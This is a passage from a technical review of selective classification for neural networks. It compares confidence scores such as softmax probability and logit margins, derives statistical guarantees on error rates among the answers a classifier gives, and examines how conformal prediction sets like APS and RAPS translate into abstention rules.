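| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.773 | 0.860 | 0.874 |
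| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 81.6% | 0.792 | 0.861 | 0.875 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84.1% | 0.824 | 0.865 | 0.877 |
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.884 |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 0.866 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.849 | 0.819 | 0.839 |

The new score clearly improved abstention for 58 of the 84 networks. On the other 26, MSP was already as good as any alternative tested, and the logit margin was sometimes worse. Accuracy alone doesn't predict which networks benefit, since EfficientNet-V2-XL did and the more accurate ViT-L/16-384 did not.

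EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose error rate under MSP can rise as coverage falls, improved most. Its normalised AURC (0 for the oracle, 1 for a random order) fell from 0.44 to 0.17. It could not reach a 2% error rate at any coverage with MSP, but did so at 55.3% coverage with the p-norm score. ViT-B/32-SAM, the less accurate network that had looked better for strict error limits, reaches 2% at only 36.2% coverage with MSP. Much of the larger network's apparent weakness came from its confidence score. After Cattelan and Silva tuned all 84 networks, ranking them by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

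The plain logit margin gave most of the benefit. It lowered normalised AURC by 0.055 on average, against 0.058 for MSP with a temperature tuned for AURC and 0.069 for the p-norm score. The probability margin lowered it by only 0.020. These averages somewhat overstate the gains, because they count a score's gain as zero on any network where it does worse than MSP. That assumes the user checks each score on labelled data first, so even the logit margin, which has nothing to tune, needs some labels to be a safe choice. The p-norm score's average gain was still 0.067 with only 500 tuning images, or one for every two classes.

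The temperature that gives the most accurate probabilities often doesn't rank inputs best. Choosing the temperature by cross-entropy, as is usual, gave an average gain of only 0.037 and made the ranking very slightly worse on VGG16.

### Underconfidence

Cattelan and Silva found that networks with many MSP values near 1 tended to rank their answers well, while the networks that needed repair tended to be underconfident. They had expected normalisation to help by correcting overconfidence instead. A network can inflate its logits during training, and they guessed that unusually large logits would mark inputs where it was likely to be wrong.

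One form of underconfidence gives too much probability to very unlikely classes, as with input B. Cattelan and Silva found that in EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th or lower together had about twice the runner-up's weight in the formula for MSP. Hundreds of classes that were almost certainly wrong therefore affected the score more than the only serious competitor did. Tuning the temperature for AURC cut their combined weight to 0.005 times the runner-up's, and p-norm normalisation cut it to 0.024 times.

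Cattelan and Silva mainly suspected two common training techniques. Label smoothing trains the network to give a little probability to every wrong class, and mixup trains it on blends of two images with blended labels. Both would plausibly inflate the tail, but they had not confirmed either as the cause.

The gains also carried over to damaged images. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% on undamaged ImageNet photos to 58.9% on photos with noise, blur and similar damage at the second of five severity levels. By abstaining, it could regain 80.8% accuracy on the images it answered, with 52.3% coverage using MSP and 58.6% using the p-norm score, although the tuning had used only undamaged images.

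### Sensitivity to scale

Liang and colleagues recommend margins for a more theoretical reason. Rescaling the logits can change the MSP ranking but not the logit-margin ranking. They argue that no scale is naturally preferable, so comparisons based on softmax scores are shaky, because rescaling alone could make a score look better or worse.

They also define a geometric margin. A network's last layer computes each logit as $z_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$, where $h$ is the input's feature vector and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are learned weights. Dividing by the length of $w_k$ gives a signed distance from the surface where that logit is zero, and the geometric margin is the gap between the two largest distances:

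$$d_k = \frac{w_k^\top h + b_k}{\lVert w_k \rVert_2}, \qquad m_d = d_{(1)} - d_{(2)}.$$

If the weight vectors have different lengths, the class with the largest distance may not be the class the network predicts. In the reported experiments, the two margins performed about equally well.

One illustration uses four overlapping round clusters of points in a plane, one per class, and the best possible linear classifier. When its logits were multiplied by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4, the curves for MSP, entropy and DOCTOR changed with the multiplier and approached the logit margin's curve as it grew. At 80% coverage, MSP mostly rejected points near the centre, where all four classes meet, while the margin rejected points along the boundaries between classes. The margin's advantage remained under small random shifts of the points, but disappeared at high coverage once the shifts were large enough to mix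 the classes thoroughly.

This example is weaker evidence against MSP than it seems, because a correct scale exists. The clusters have a variance of 0.15 in each direction, so multiplying the logits by $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$ gives the exact class probabilities, and MSP at that scale is optimal. All four multipliers were smaller, so the softmax outputs were always underconfident. The example shows that underconfidence harms MSP, which fits Cattelan and Silva's finding, but it doesn't show that a margin beats a well-scaled MSP. Insensitivity to scale also doesn't prove that a score is good, since a score that gave every input the same value would be insensitive too.

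The tests on real networks are more persuasive. The table gives AURC in percent, and lower is better. The altered inputs are damaged photos for the four ImageNet networks, pictures from new camera locations for iWildCam (a wildlife benchmark), and reviews by new users for Amazon (a benchmark for predicting star ratings).

| Network or task | Logit margin, ordinary | MSP, ordinary | Logit margin, with altered | MSP, with altered |
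|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 2.39 | 3.38 | 4.77 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.02 | 3.66 | 8.20 | 8.70 |
| ResNeXt | 3.17 | 4.11 | 9.38 | 10.3 |
| VOLO | 3.44 | 3.72 | 9.72 | 9.59 |
| iWildCam | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Amazon | 12.5 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 14.0 |

The margin helped on ordinary ImageNet photos but made little difference on iWildCam and Amazon. The gains were largest among the most confident answers. Averaged over all coverages up to 10%, EVA's selective risk on ordinary photos was 0.16% with the logit margin and 3.20% with MSP. On iWildCam, the figures were 1.63% and 1.45%, slightly in MSP's favour. Liang and colleagues conclude that margins perform comparably to softmax scores or better, and these numbers broadly support that, though the margin sometimes did slightly worse.

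### A later test

Heng and Soh compared the logit margin with MSP again and found similar results. On a version of EVA, the margin lowered AURC on ordinary ImageNet photos from 3.32% to 2.33%. Average AURC over four test sets, three of which included altered or newly collected images, fell from 5.43% to 4.11%. On Amazon reviews, MSP was again slightly better, at 12.2% against 12.4%. EVA and Amazon both appear in the earlier study, so this is closer to a replication than to evidence from new settings.

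The new case was CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Here the margin reduced AURC on ImageNet from 9.08% to 4.83%. Part of this gap may come from the scale of the softmax. MSP and the maximum logit had identical AURCs on this test, as expected if the softmax outputs were almost flat. At a very high temperature, MSP ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the average logit, which gives nearly the same order as the maximum logit if the average barely varies. Tuning the temperature might have closed much of the gap.

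Adding MSP to the margin hardly improved it on CLIP, but adding information from the network's features did. Heng and Soh compared each image's distance to training images that the network had classified correctly with its distance to those the network had misclassified. Combining this with the margin lowered AURC on ImageNet from 4.83% to 3.98%. The method needs labelled training images.

### Why the choice needs labels

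Jiang and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from a network's scores on unlabelled inputs whether a margin would beat the top score. They construct two situations with identical scores and the same overall accuracy of 50%. The top answer is right exactly when the margin is above its median in the first situation, and exactly when the top score is above its median in the second. The margin and the top score are independent, so at 50% coverage the better of the two selects only correct answers, while half the answers selected by the other are wrong.

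Their proof concerns raw scores, but inputs A and B show that the same problem arises with MSP. Suppose the network gets exactly one of them right. The probabilities are the same whichever it is, but MSP ranks the pair correctly if it's A and the margin does if it's B.

### When no class is right

A margin also discards information about how well an input fits any class. *The Margin Knows the Background* splits the top two logits into their gap, which it calls separability, and their average, which it calls typicality. The maximum logit equals the typicality plus half the separability. The logit margin keeps only the separability, so logits of 12 and 10 have the same margin as logits of 3 and 1.

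Jiang and colleagues find that this loss helps with one decision and hurts with another. They used Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes by how well they explain a patient's symptoms, on cases of very rare disease. Its first suggestion was right in 13.3% of cases. Among the 10% of cases with the largest margins it was right in 29.0%, while the raw top score gave no usable threshold. (Softmax also removes any constant that all classes share, so this is not a comparison with MSP.)

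Jiang and colleagues also tested how well the margin predicts whether the list contains a right answer at all. They used SciFact, a benchmark for finding research abstracts that bear on a scientific claim, and hid some of the relevant abstracts. The margin predicted whether the first result was right better than the raw top score did, but it was the worst of three signals at predicting whether any relevant abstract was left to find.

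## How is a threshold set so that the error rate is guaranteed?

Setting a threshold for a fixed coverage requires only unlabelled data, but limiting the error rate requires labels. A guarantee must also allow for chance variation in the sample, since a threshold can meet the error limit on one sample and exceed it on later data.

### A fixed coverage

The usual way to reach a target coverage $c$ is to refuse the lowest-scoring fraction $1-c$ of a sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, recommend using held-out inputs as the sample, because a threshold set on training data can miss the target badly.

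The sample's coverage will differ somewhat from the true coverage. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, gives a margin of

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of held-out inputs and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure. With 5,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points, so a target of 80% gives a true coverage between 78.1% and 81.9% with 95% confidence. Someone who needs at least 80% can follow *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) and lower the threshold until the bottom of the range reaches 80%, which here means accepting 81.9% of the sample.

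Strictly, Hoeffding's inequality applies to a threshold fixed before seeing the sample, but this threshold is chosen using the sample. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) handles this by applying the inequality at the true percentile. Suppose the chosen threshold accepts 80% of the sample but has a true coverage below 78.1%. Then it is stricter than the threshold whose true coverage is exactly 78.1%, so that more lenient threshold also accepts at least 80% of the sample. The more lenient threshold's sample coverage therefore exceeds its true coverage by at least 1.9 points. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this because the more lenient threshold doesn't depend on the sample.

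The argument works because lowering a threshold can only raise coverage. (Hoeffding's margin is also generous. If no two scores tie, the exact distribution gives a margin of about 1.1 points in this example.)

### Why a fixed error rate is harder

Selective risk can rise or fall when the threshold drops, as the ten-input example showed, so the same argument doesn't apply to it. Choosing the lowest threshold at which the calibration set's error rate meets the target doesn't guarantee that the true error rate will meet it. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this procedure on detectors of abnormal machine sounds and of AI-generated images. The true error rate exceeded the target in 49–73% of cases.

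A failure rate of around half is expected, because when the observed error rate is right at the limit, the true rate is about as likely to be above it as below. Picking the most favourable of many thresholds raises the failure rate further, because it tends to select thresholds whose error on the calibration set was low by chance.

A safer rule requires an upper bound on the error rate to meet the target. For a threshold fixed in advance, each accepted input is wrong with the same probability, the selective risk $R$. As *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) sets out, the number of errors among $n$ accepted inputs therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. If $e$ of them are wrong, the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value $b$ that solves

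$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

If the true error rate were $b$, a result this good or better would have probability $\delta$, and any higher error rate would make it less likely.

### The price in labelled data

With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$. For 500 accepted inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, $b$ is about 0.6%, so an error rate that high is still compatible with 500 correct answers. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 accepted inputs without an error.

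Even a few errors sharply increase the number of accepted inputs needed to certify a limit. Five errors among 1,000 accepted inputs is an observed error rate of 0.5%, but the upper bound is just over 1%, so the sample isn't quite enough to certify a 1% limit. Only accepted inputs count towards the sample, so a system with 50% coverage needs twice as many labelled inputs as the bound requires.

Hoeffding's inequality also gives an upper bound on the error rate, but a much weaker one when errors are rare. For 500 accepted inputs without an error, it gives 5.5%, because it allows for as much variability as there would be at an error rate of 50%.

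### Selection with guaranteed risk

The 2017 paper by Geifman and El-Yaniv uses the exact bound in an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled examples, a target risk $r^*$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm then does the following:

1. Sort the examples by confidence score.
2. Use the score of the middle example as a threshold, and count the errors among the examples it accepts.
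3. Compute the exact binomial bound, with $\delta/k$ in place of $\delta$, where $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ is the number of search steps.
4. If the bound is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. After $k$ steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 examples there are 13 steps. Dividing $\delta$ by 13 keeps the total chance of a wrong bound below $\delta$, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The last threshold tried may have failed its test, so the user should check that the returned bound meets the target or use the lowest threshold that passed.

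With a failure probability of $\delta = 0.001$, at most one randomly drawn calibration set in 1,000 should produce a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the bound. The guarantee covers the average error rate over all answered inputs, so it doesn't mean that any particular answer is 99.9% certain.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used $\delta = 0.001$ throughout. They split each benchmark's validation images in half, ran SGR with the MSP score on one half and tested the resulting threshold on the other. The table gives some of their results. In the top-5 task, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

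| Task and network | Target | Error on calibration half | Test error | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.60% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.19% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 9.27% | 9.38% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet top-1, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.61% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.81% | 1.89% | 59.4% |

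The paper's best-known result, in the last row, is a 2% top-5 error at almost 60% coverage. The older VGG-16 network reached 53.5% coverage at the same target. Test error stayed below the reported bound in all 38 experiments.

But the reported bounds appear to be too low. In the first row, SGR accepted about 3,911 calibration images, of which about 31 were wrong. With $\delta/13$, the exact formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, while the paper reports 0.99%. For the ImageNet top-5 result, about 269 errors among 14,845 accepted images give a bound of about 2.3%, while the paper reports 2.00%. The measured test errors show that the thresholds worked well, but the claim of 99.9% confidence at those exact targets doesn't follow from the published counts.

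### Does the proof cover the search?

The proof of SGR's guarantee applies the binomial bound to each step as if its threshold were fixed, but only the position of the first threshold is fixed. Each later threshold depends on whether the earlier ones passed, so it depends on the same labels that the algorithm uses to test it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which uses SGR to decide when to trust the identification of a molecule from its mass spectrum, likewise states the bound for a fixed threshold and then searches with $\delta/k$.

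The gap is harmless if the candidate thresholds are fixed in advance and selective risk never falls as coverage grows. Call a threshold safe if its true risk meets the target. If a safe threshold fails its test by chance, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which are all safe, so it cannot end on an unsafe one. The first time an unsafe threshold passes, every earlier test must therefore have given the right result. Right results always lead the search through the same sequence of at most $k$ thresholds, whatever the calibration labels, so dividing $\delta$ by $k$ is enough to keep the probability that an unsafe threshold passes at or below $\delta$.

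In practice, though, the error rate sometimes rises as coverage falls, as it does for EfficientNet-V2-XL with MSP. The search might then reach an unsafe threshold by many different paths. A simple fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the total number of candidate thresholds. With 5,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.001$, this raises the bound for an error-free sample by about 63% compared with dividing by 13.

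### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. In one version, fixed-sequence testing, the user lists the candidate thresholds before seeing the calibration data, usually from strictest to most lenient. The procedure tests each in turn with the full $\delta$ instead of dividing $\delta$ among them, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

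A threshold is unsafe if its true risk exceeds the target. The procedure can return an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. That threshold is unknown, but its place on the list doesn't depend on the calibration data. The guarantee holds even if selective risk doesn't rise steadily with coverage.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 calibration inputs, a 5% target and $\delta = 0.05$.

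| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed risk | Exact bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.3% | pass |
| 0.95 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 3.2% | pass |
| 0.90 | 700 | 21 | 3.0% | 4.3% | pass |
| 0.80 | 800 | 34 | 4.3% | 5.6% | fail, stop |
| 0.60 | 950 | 35 | 3.7% | 4.9% | not tested |

Fixed-sequence testing returns a threshold of 0.90, with 70% coverage. Computing all five bounds separately and taking the most lenient threshold that met the target would give 0.60, with 95% coverage. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) calls this greedy method pointwise calibration. Each bound is valid by itself, but because the user selects from five, the probability that the chosen one is wrong can exceed 5%.

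Fixed-sequence testing is weakest at the start, where a very strict threshold accepts too few inputs to pass even with no errors. Certifying a 1% risk at 95% confidence takes at least 299 accepted inputs, so the procedure stops immediately if its first threshold accepts fewer. In an ImageNet experiment with a 15% target and $\delta = 0.1$, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. With 25 accepted images, a threshold passes with one error but fails with two. A couple of errors among the most confident predictions can therefore end the procedure before it reaches a useful coverage.

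Starting at several points on the list and dividing $\delta$ among them reduces this risk. In experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that both versions gave much more useful thresholds than the Bonferroni correction. A bound valid for all thresholds at once performed poorly, as they expected, because it solves a harder problem than choosing one threshold.

### A comparison of nine bounds

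*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) compares nine types of bound using classifiers that sort users' requests by intent, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather. A system that recognises the intent can reuse a stored response instead of calling a large language model.

Basu's risk is the share of *all* inputs that the system answers wrongly, which is the quantity that AUGRC averages. If a system answers half its inputs and 5% of all inputs get a wrong answer, the selective risk is 10%. The limits below are therefore more lenient than the same limits on selective risk.

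The table gives test coverage on MASSIVE, a set of 1,102 requests with eight intents, after calibration on 549 of them with $\delta = 0.1$. A dash means no threshold could be certified.

| Bound | 1% limit | 2% limit | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, $\delta$ divided among 100 thresholds | – | – | – | 73.8% |
| Hoeffding, fixed sequence | – | – | 51.5% | 94.0% |
| Exact binomial, fixed sequence | 48.5% | 59.1% | 83.9% | 100% |
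| Betting, fixed sequence | 6.0% | 62.7% | 83.9% | 96.0% |

Fixed-sequence testing shrank Hoeffding's margin from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points. It also needed fewer labels to certify any coverage. At the 10% error limit, it certified 62% coverage on average with 150 calibration requests, while the version that divides $\delta$ certified nothing until it had 400. However, the 10% limit is easy to meet, because the classifier was wrong on only 9.0% of test requests without abstaining.

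A betting bound goes through the calibration examples one at a time and places imaginary bets against each candidate error rate. It rules out a rate once the winnings reach $1/\delta$ times the initial stake. Basu describes betting as the tightest method that uses no data from another domain, but on MASSIVE the exact binomial bound did better at the 1% and 10% limits and tied at 5%. On NyayaBench v2, a harder set with 20 intents and only 134 calibration requests, betting did better at lenient limits. At a 20% limit it reached 41.1% coverage, against 32.9% for the exact binomial bound, but at 10% both reached 18.5%. The other two datasets used simulated confidence scores, so they provide little evidence about real classifiers.

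Basu also compared selective prediction with split-conformal prediction, which calibrates its label sets on held-out data. On MASSIVE with a 10% limit, the conformal sets contained the true label 90.4% of the time and had 1.67 labels on average. Selective prediction with Hoeffding's bound and a fixed sequence gave a single label for 94.0% of requests, and that label was wrong for 6.3% of all requests. Basu concludes that selective prediction suits a system that must commit to one response.

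That conclusion is reasonable, but the reported set sizes can't all be right. Conformal sets should shrink or stay the same size when they are allowed to miss the true label more often. In Basu's results, the average size on MASSIVE grows from 1.15 to 2.32 labels as the allowed miss rate rises from 1% to 20%. On NyayaBench v2, the sets at the 1% level average exactly one label and always contain the true label, although Basu puts that classifier's error rate at 44%. The numbers are therefore poor evidence of how large conformal sets need to be.

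### When the calibration data mislead

All these guarantees assume that the calibration examples are independent draws from the same population as future inputs, and that the score was fixed before anyone used the calibration labels. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) measured what happens when these assumptions fail. The task was to accept or review individual values, such as prices, that a language model had extracted from shop receipts, with a target error rate of 10% among accepted values.

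Fitting a flexible score and setting its threshold on the same receipts gave an error rate of 12.7%, and the rate exceeded 10% in 38 of 40 random splits. Using separate receipts for the two steps lowered the error rate to 9.2%, but also lowered coverage from 41.6% to 26.6%. Reusing the data had much less effect on a simple score with five parameters, which had an error rate of 10.5%, so the mistake is easy to overlook until someone switches to a more flexible score.

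Errors on the same receipt also tend to occur together. Gurram estimates that this roughly halved the effective number of calibration examples. A certificate that treated values as independent allowed 17.1% coverage, while one that treated only whole receipts as independent allowed 6.0%.

A different failure occurred when one of the inputs to the score was missing, which gave many values the same score. Even the strictest available threshold then accepted 245 values, 11.4% of them wrong, so certification was practically impossible.

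Gurram's 9.2% came from a rule with a weaker guarantee, which is meant to control the error rate only on average over calibration sets. The rule adds one to both the number of errors and the number of accepted values before comparing their ratio with the target. In a larger experiment, the same approach gave an average error rate of 9.6%, but the rate exceeded 10% in 47.5% of splits. Someone who calibrates a system once and relies on it for a year would probably want the high-confidence guarantee.

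Guarantees that hold on average are also harder to derive for selective risk, which can rise or fall as the threshold increases, than for quantities that move in only one direction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives one from the procedure's stability, meaning how little the result changes when one calibration example is left out.

### Any score can have a guarantee

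The binomial bound uses only the number of accepted inputs and the number of errors among them, so it is equally valid for MSP, a margin, a learned gate or random numbers. But a poor ranking puts more errors among the accepted inputs, so fewer thresholds pass. If a network has a 7% error rate and the target is 5%, a random score has a selective risk of 7% at every coverage, so usually no threshold would pass and the classifier would abstain on every input.

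Gogulapati applied the same certificate to several scores on a CIFAR-10 network with 92.9% accuracy. The scores included MSP, entropy, the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class, and a combination of all three. The table gives the test coverage certified for a 5% target with 250, 500 and 1,000 calibration labels.

| Score | AUROC | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | Test error, 1,000 labels |
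|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| All three | 0.881 | – | 67.7% | 80.6% | 2.21% |
| Distance | 0.822 | – | – | 62.0% | 1.65% |

All the certified thresholds met the target on the test images, but scores that ranked images better let the classifier answer far more of them. The difference was largest when labels were scarce. Gogulapati divided a 5% failure probability among 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size. Certifying a 5% risk then requires at least 171 accepted images with no errors. With 250 labels, that means no errors among the most confident 68%. At 70% coverage on the test set, the error rate was 0.61% for MSP and 2.24% for distance, or about one and four errors per 175 images.

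The division by 315 is also why the test errors are so far below 5%. With 1,000 labels, the MSP threshold accepted 845 calibration images with 15 errors, which gave a bound of 4.04%. If Gogulapati had planned to test only that threshold, the same 15 errors would have given a bound of 2.7%.

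## How do adaptive prediction sets become an abstention rule?

APS and other conformal methods output sets of labels, so using them for abstention requires deciding which sets count as an answer, usually those with exactly one label. With APS, the result depends heavily on how the method handles the last label in the set. One version is equivalent to an MSP threshold, while another abstains on the inputs where the network is most confident.

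### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when label $y$ seems a poor fit for input $x$. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used form, split conformal prediction. It takes a trained network and $n$ labelled calibration examples:

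1. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration example.
2. Take the $k$-th smallest of these scores as the threshold $q$, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of sets that miss the true label.
3. For a new input, keep every label whose score is at most $q$.

With 1,000 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 901st smallest score. If a new example comes from the same source, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the true label when that score is in one of the lowest 901 places, which happens with probability 901/1,001, or just over 90%. The formula for $k$ uses $n+1$ instead of $n$ to count the new example, which matters most for small calibration sets. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and fewer than nine calibration examples, $k$ exceeds $n$ (Yildirim and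 Skarga-Bandurova, 2026, *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*). The threshold is then infinite and every set contains every label.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally probable. This is slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one population, as Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) note in *Classification with Reject Option*. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes the odds for the next. Data collected over time often aren't exchangeable, because later examples can differ systematically from earlier ones.

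If the examples are exchangeable, the prediction set $\mathcal{C}(x)$ satisfies

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; \Pr[y \in \mathcal{C}(x)] \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The upper limit also requires that no two scores tie. The lower limit holds even for a useless network, whose sets have to be large. But the lower limit applies to set coverage averaged over calibration sets and inputs, so set coverage can fall below 90% for a particular calibration set and can be much lower for hard inputs than for easy ones.

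### The oracle set and the cumulative score

*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) introduced APS to make coverage more even across easy and hard inputs. The method starts from an imaginary oracle that knows the true class probabilities. For each input, the oracle adds classes from most to least likely until their total probability reaches $1-\alpha$. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it includes two classes for 90% coverage and one for 50%.

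The one-label set contains the true label 60% of the time, which is above the 50% target. To hit the target exactly, the oracle drops the last label at random with probability $(0.6 - 0.5)/0.6 = 1/6$. The set then contains the true label with probability $0.6 \times 5/6 = 0.5$. Since the last label is the only one in this set, the set is empty one time in six.

A real network has only softmax outputs, which may be wrong, so APS calibrates the total instead of using $1-\alpha$ directly. If sets that hold 93% of the softmax probability turn out to contain the true label 90% of the time, the total to use for a 90% target is 93%. In conformal terms, the score of a label is the softmax probability that APS has to add up to reach it. For the label ranked $r$-th,

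$$s = \sigma_{(1)} + \dots + \sigma_{(r-1)} + u\,\sigma_{(r)},$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The random number does the same job as the oracle's random dropping. (The published algorithm takes the $k$-th *largest* calibration score as the threshold, but the guarantee needs the $k$-th smallest.)

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) consider the random number of little practical importance in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, because it changes a set by at most one label. That is reasonable when people use the sets as shortlists, but if a system answers only when the set has exactly one label, a one-label change can determine whether it answers or abstains.

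### A simpler score

The least ambiguous set-valued classifier (LAC) scores each label $y$ by $1 - \sigma_y$, using only that label's softmax output $\sigma_y$. Its sets contain every label whose softmax output is at least $t = 1 - q$. If the softmax outputs are the true probabilities, these sets have the smallest possible average size for a given set coverage.

LAC keeps its sets small by often leaving out the true class on hard inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared LAC and APS on ImageNet with ResNet-152, a network with 78% accuracy, at a target coverage of 90%. LAC sets had 1.76 labels on average and APS sets had 10.4. LAC sets always contained the true class when it had the largest softmax output, but only 23% of the time when it ranked fourth to sixth, and never when it ranked lower. APS sets contained it 95% of the time when it ranked first, 68% when it ranked fourth to sixth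 and 55% when it ranked 11th to 100th.

APS's 95% coverage on images that ResNet-152 classified correctly is a problem for abstention. An APS set contains the top label unless it is empty, so about 5% of those images got an empty set. A singleton rule would therefore withhold roughly 780 correct answers out of 20,000 images, partly by chance.

### Penalising long sets

APS sets can be very long because low-ranked softmax outputs are mostly noise, so unlikely classes are ranked almost at random. If the true class is often among them, the calibrated probability total must be high enough to include it, which adds many wrong labels to other sets too.

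Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed as a remedy, add a penalty to the score of every label beyond rank $k_{\text{reg}}$:

$$s_{\text{RAPS}} = s + \lambda \max(0,\; r - k_{\text{reg}}).$$

With $k_{\text{reg}} = 5$, the score adds $\lambda$ for the sixth label, $2\lambda$ for the seventh, and so on. On ResNeXt-101, another ImageNet network, choosing $k_{\text{reg}}$ and $\lambda$ to keep sets small cut the average set size from 19.7 labels to 2.0 at the same 90% set coverage.

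The penalty can reduce the number of singletons. The table shows how many of 20,000 ImageNet images got a set of each size with ResNet-152 and $k_{\text{reg}} = 5$.

| Labels in the set | APS ($\lambda = 0$) | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 11,627 | 11,225 | 10,027 |
| 2–3 | 3,687 | 3,741 | 3,922 |
| 4–6 | 1,239 | 1,706 | 6,051 |
| 7–10 | 688 | 1,314 | 0 |
| 11–100 | 2,207 | 2,014 | 0 |
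| 101–1,000 | 552 | 0 | 0 |

The heaviest penalty eliminated all the long sets but reduced the share of sets with at most one label from 58% to 50%. Shorter sets omit the correct label for more of the hard images, so calibration compensates by adding labels to the sets for easy ones. Average set size is therefore a poor guide to how often a singleton rule will answer.

### From a set to a decision

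The usual rule is to answer when the prediction set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues formalise this rule for two classes. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also uses it, sending both empty and two-label sets to a human.

Both works interpret an empty set as a sign of an unusual input and a two-label set as a sign of an ambiguous one. This makes sense for a score that can rate every label as a poor fit at once, but not for APS, where an empty set can come from a high softmax output or an unlucky random number. It also fails for LAC with two softmax outputs. These sum to one, so both can be below the cutoff only when they are close to 0.5, and an empty set then means a near tie. In Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova's tests of classifiers that check passport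 photos, 6.4% of LAC sets were empty and 1.0% had two labels, so most of the abstentions were near ties.

A set with several labels has an advantage over a plain threshold. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to the pooled probabilities of several AI agents, points out that the set shows which answers are still plausible. A person who takes over a refused case can start from those answers.

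### When does a set contain exactly one label?

Suppose there is no random number. APS adds up softmax outputs from the top until the total reaches $q$, and then has to keep or drop the label that took the total to $q$ or past it. This choice gives two versions:

- The *inclusive* version keeps that label, so the set is the smallest one whose total is at least $q$.
- The *exclusive* version keeps a label only if the total up to and including it is at most $q$.

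An inclusive set has one label exactly when the top label reaches $q$ by itself:

$$\sigma_{(1)} \ge q.$$

Answering only on inclusive singletons is equivalent to thresholding MSP, so it produces the same ranking of inputs and the same risk-coverage curve. The conformal step only chooses the point on that curve, and it does so to control set coverage, not the error rate among the answers. RAPS changes the value of $q$, but its singleton rule is still an MSP threshold as long as $k_{\text{reg}}$ is at least 1, because the top label then has no penalty.

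An exclusive set has one label when the top label fits within $q$ and the runner-up does not:

$$\sigma_{(1)} \le q < \sigma_{(1)} + \sigma_{(2)}.$$

If the MSP is above $q$, even the top label is excluded and the set is empty, so this version abstains when a prediction is sufficiently confident.

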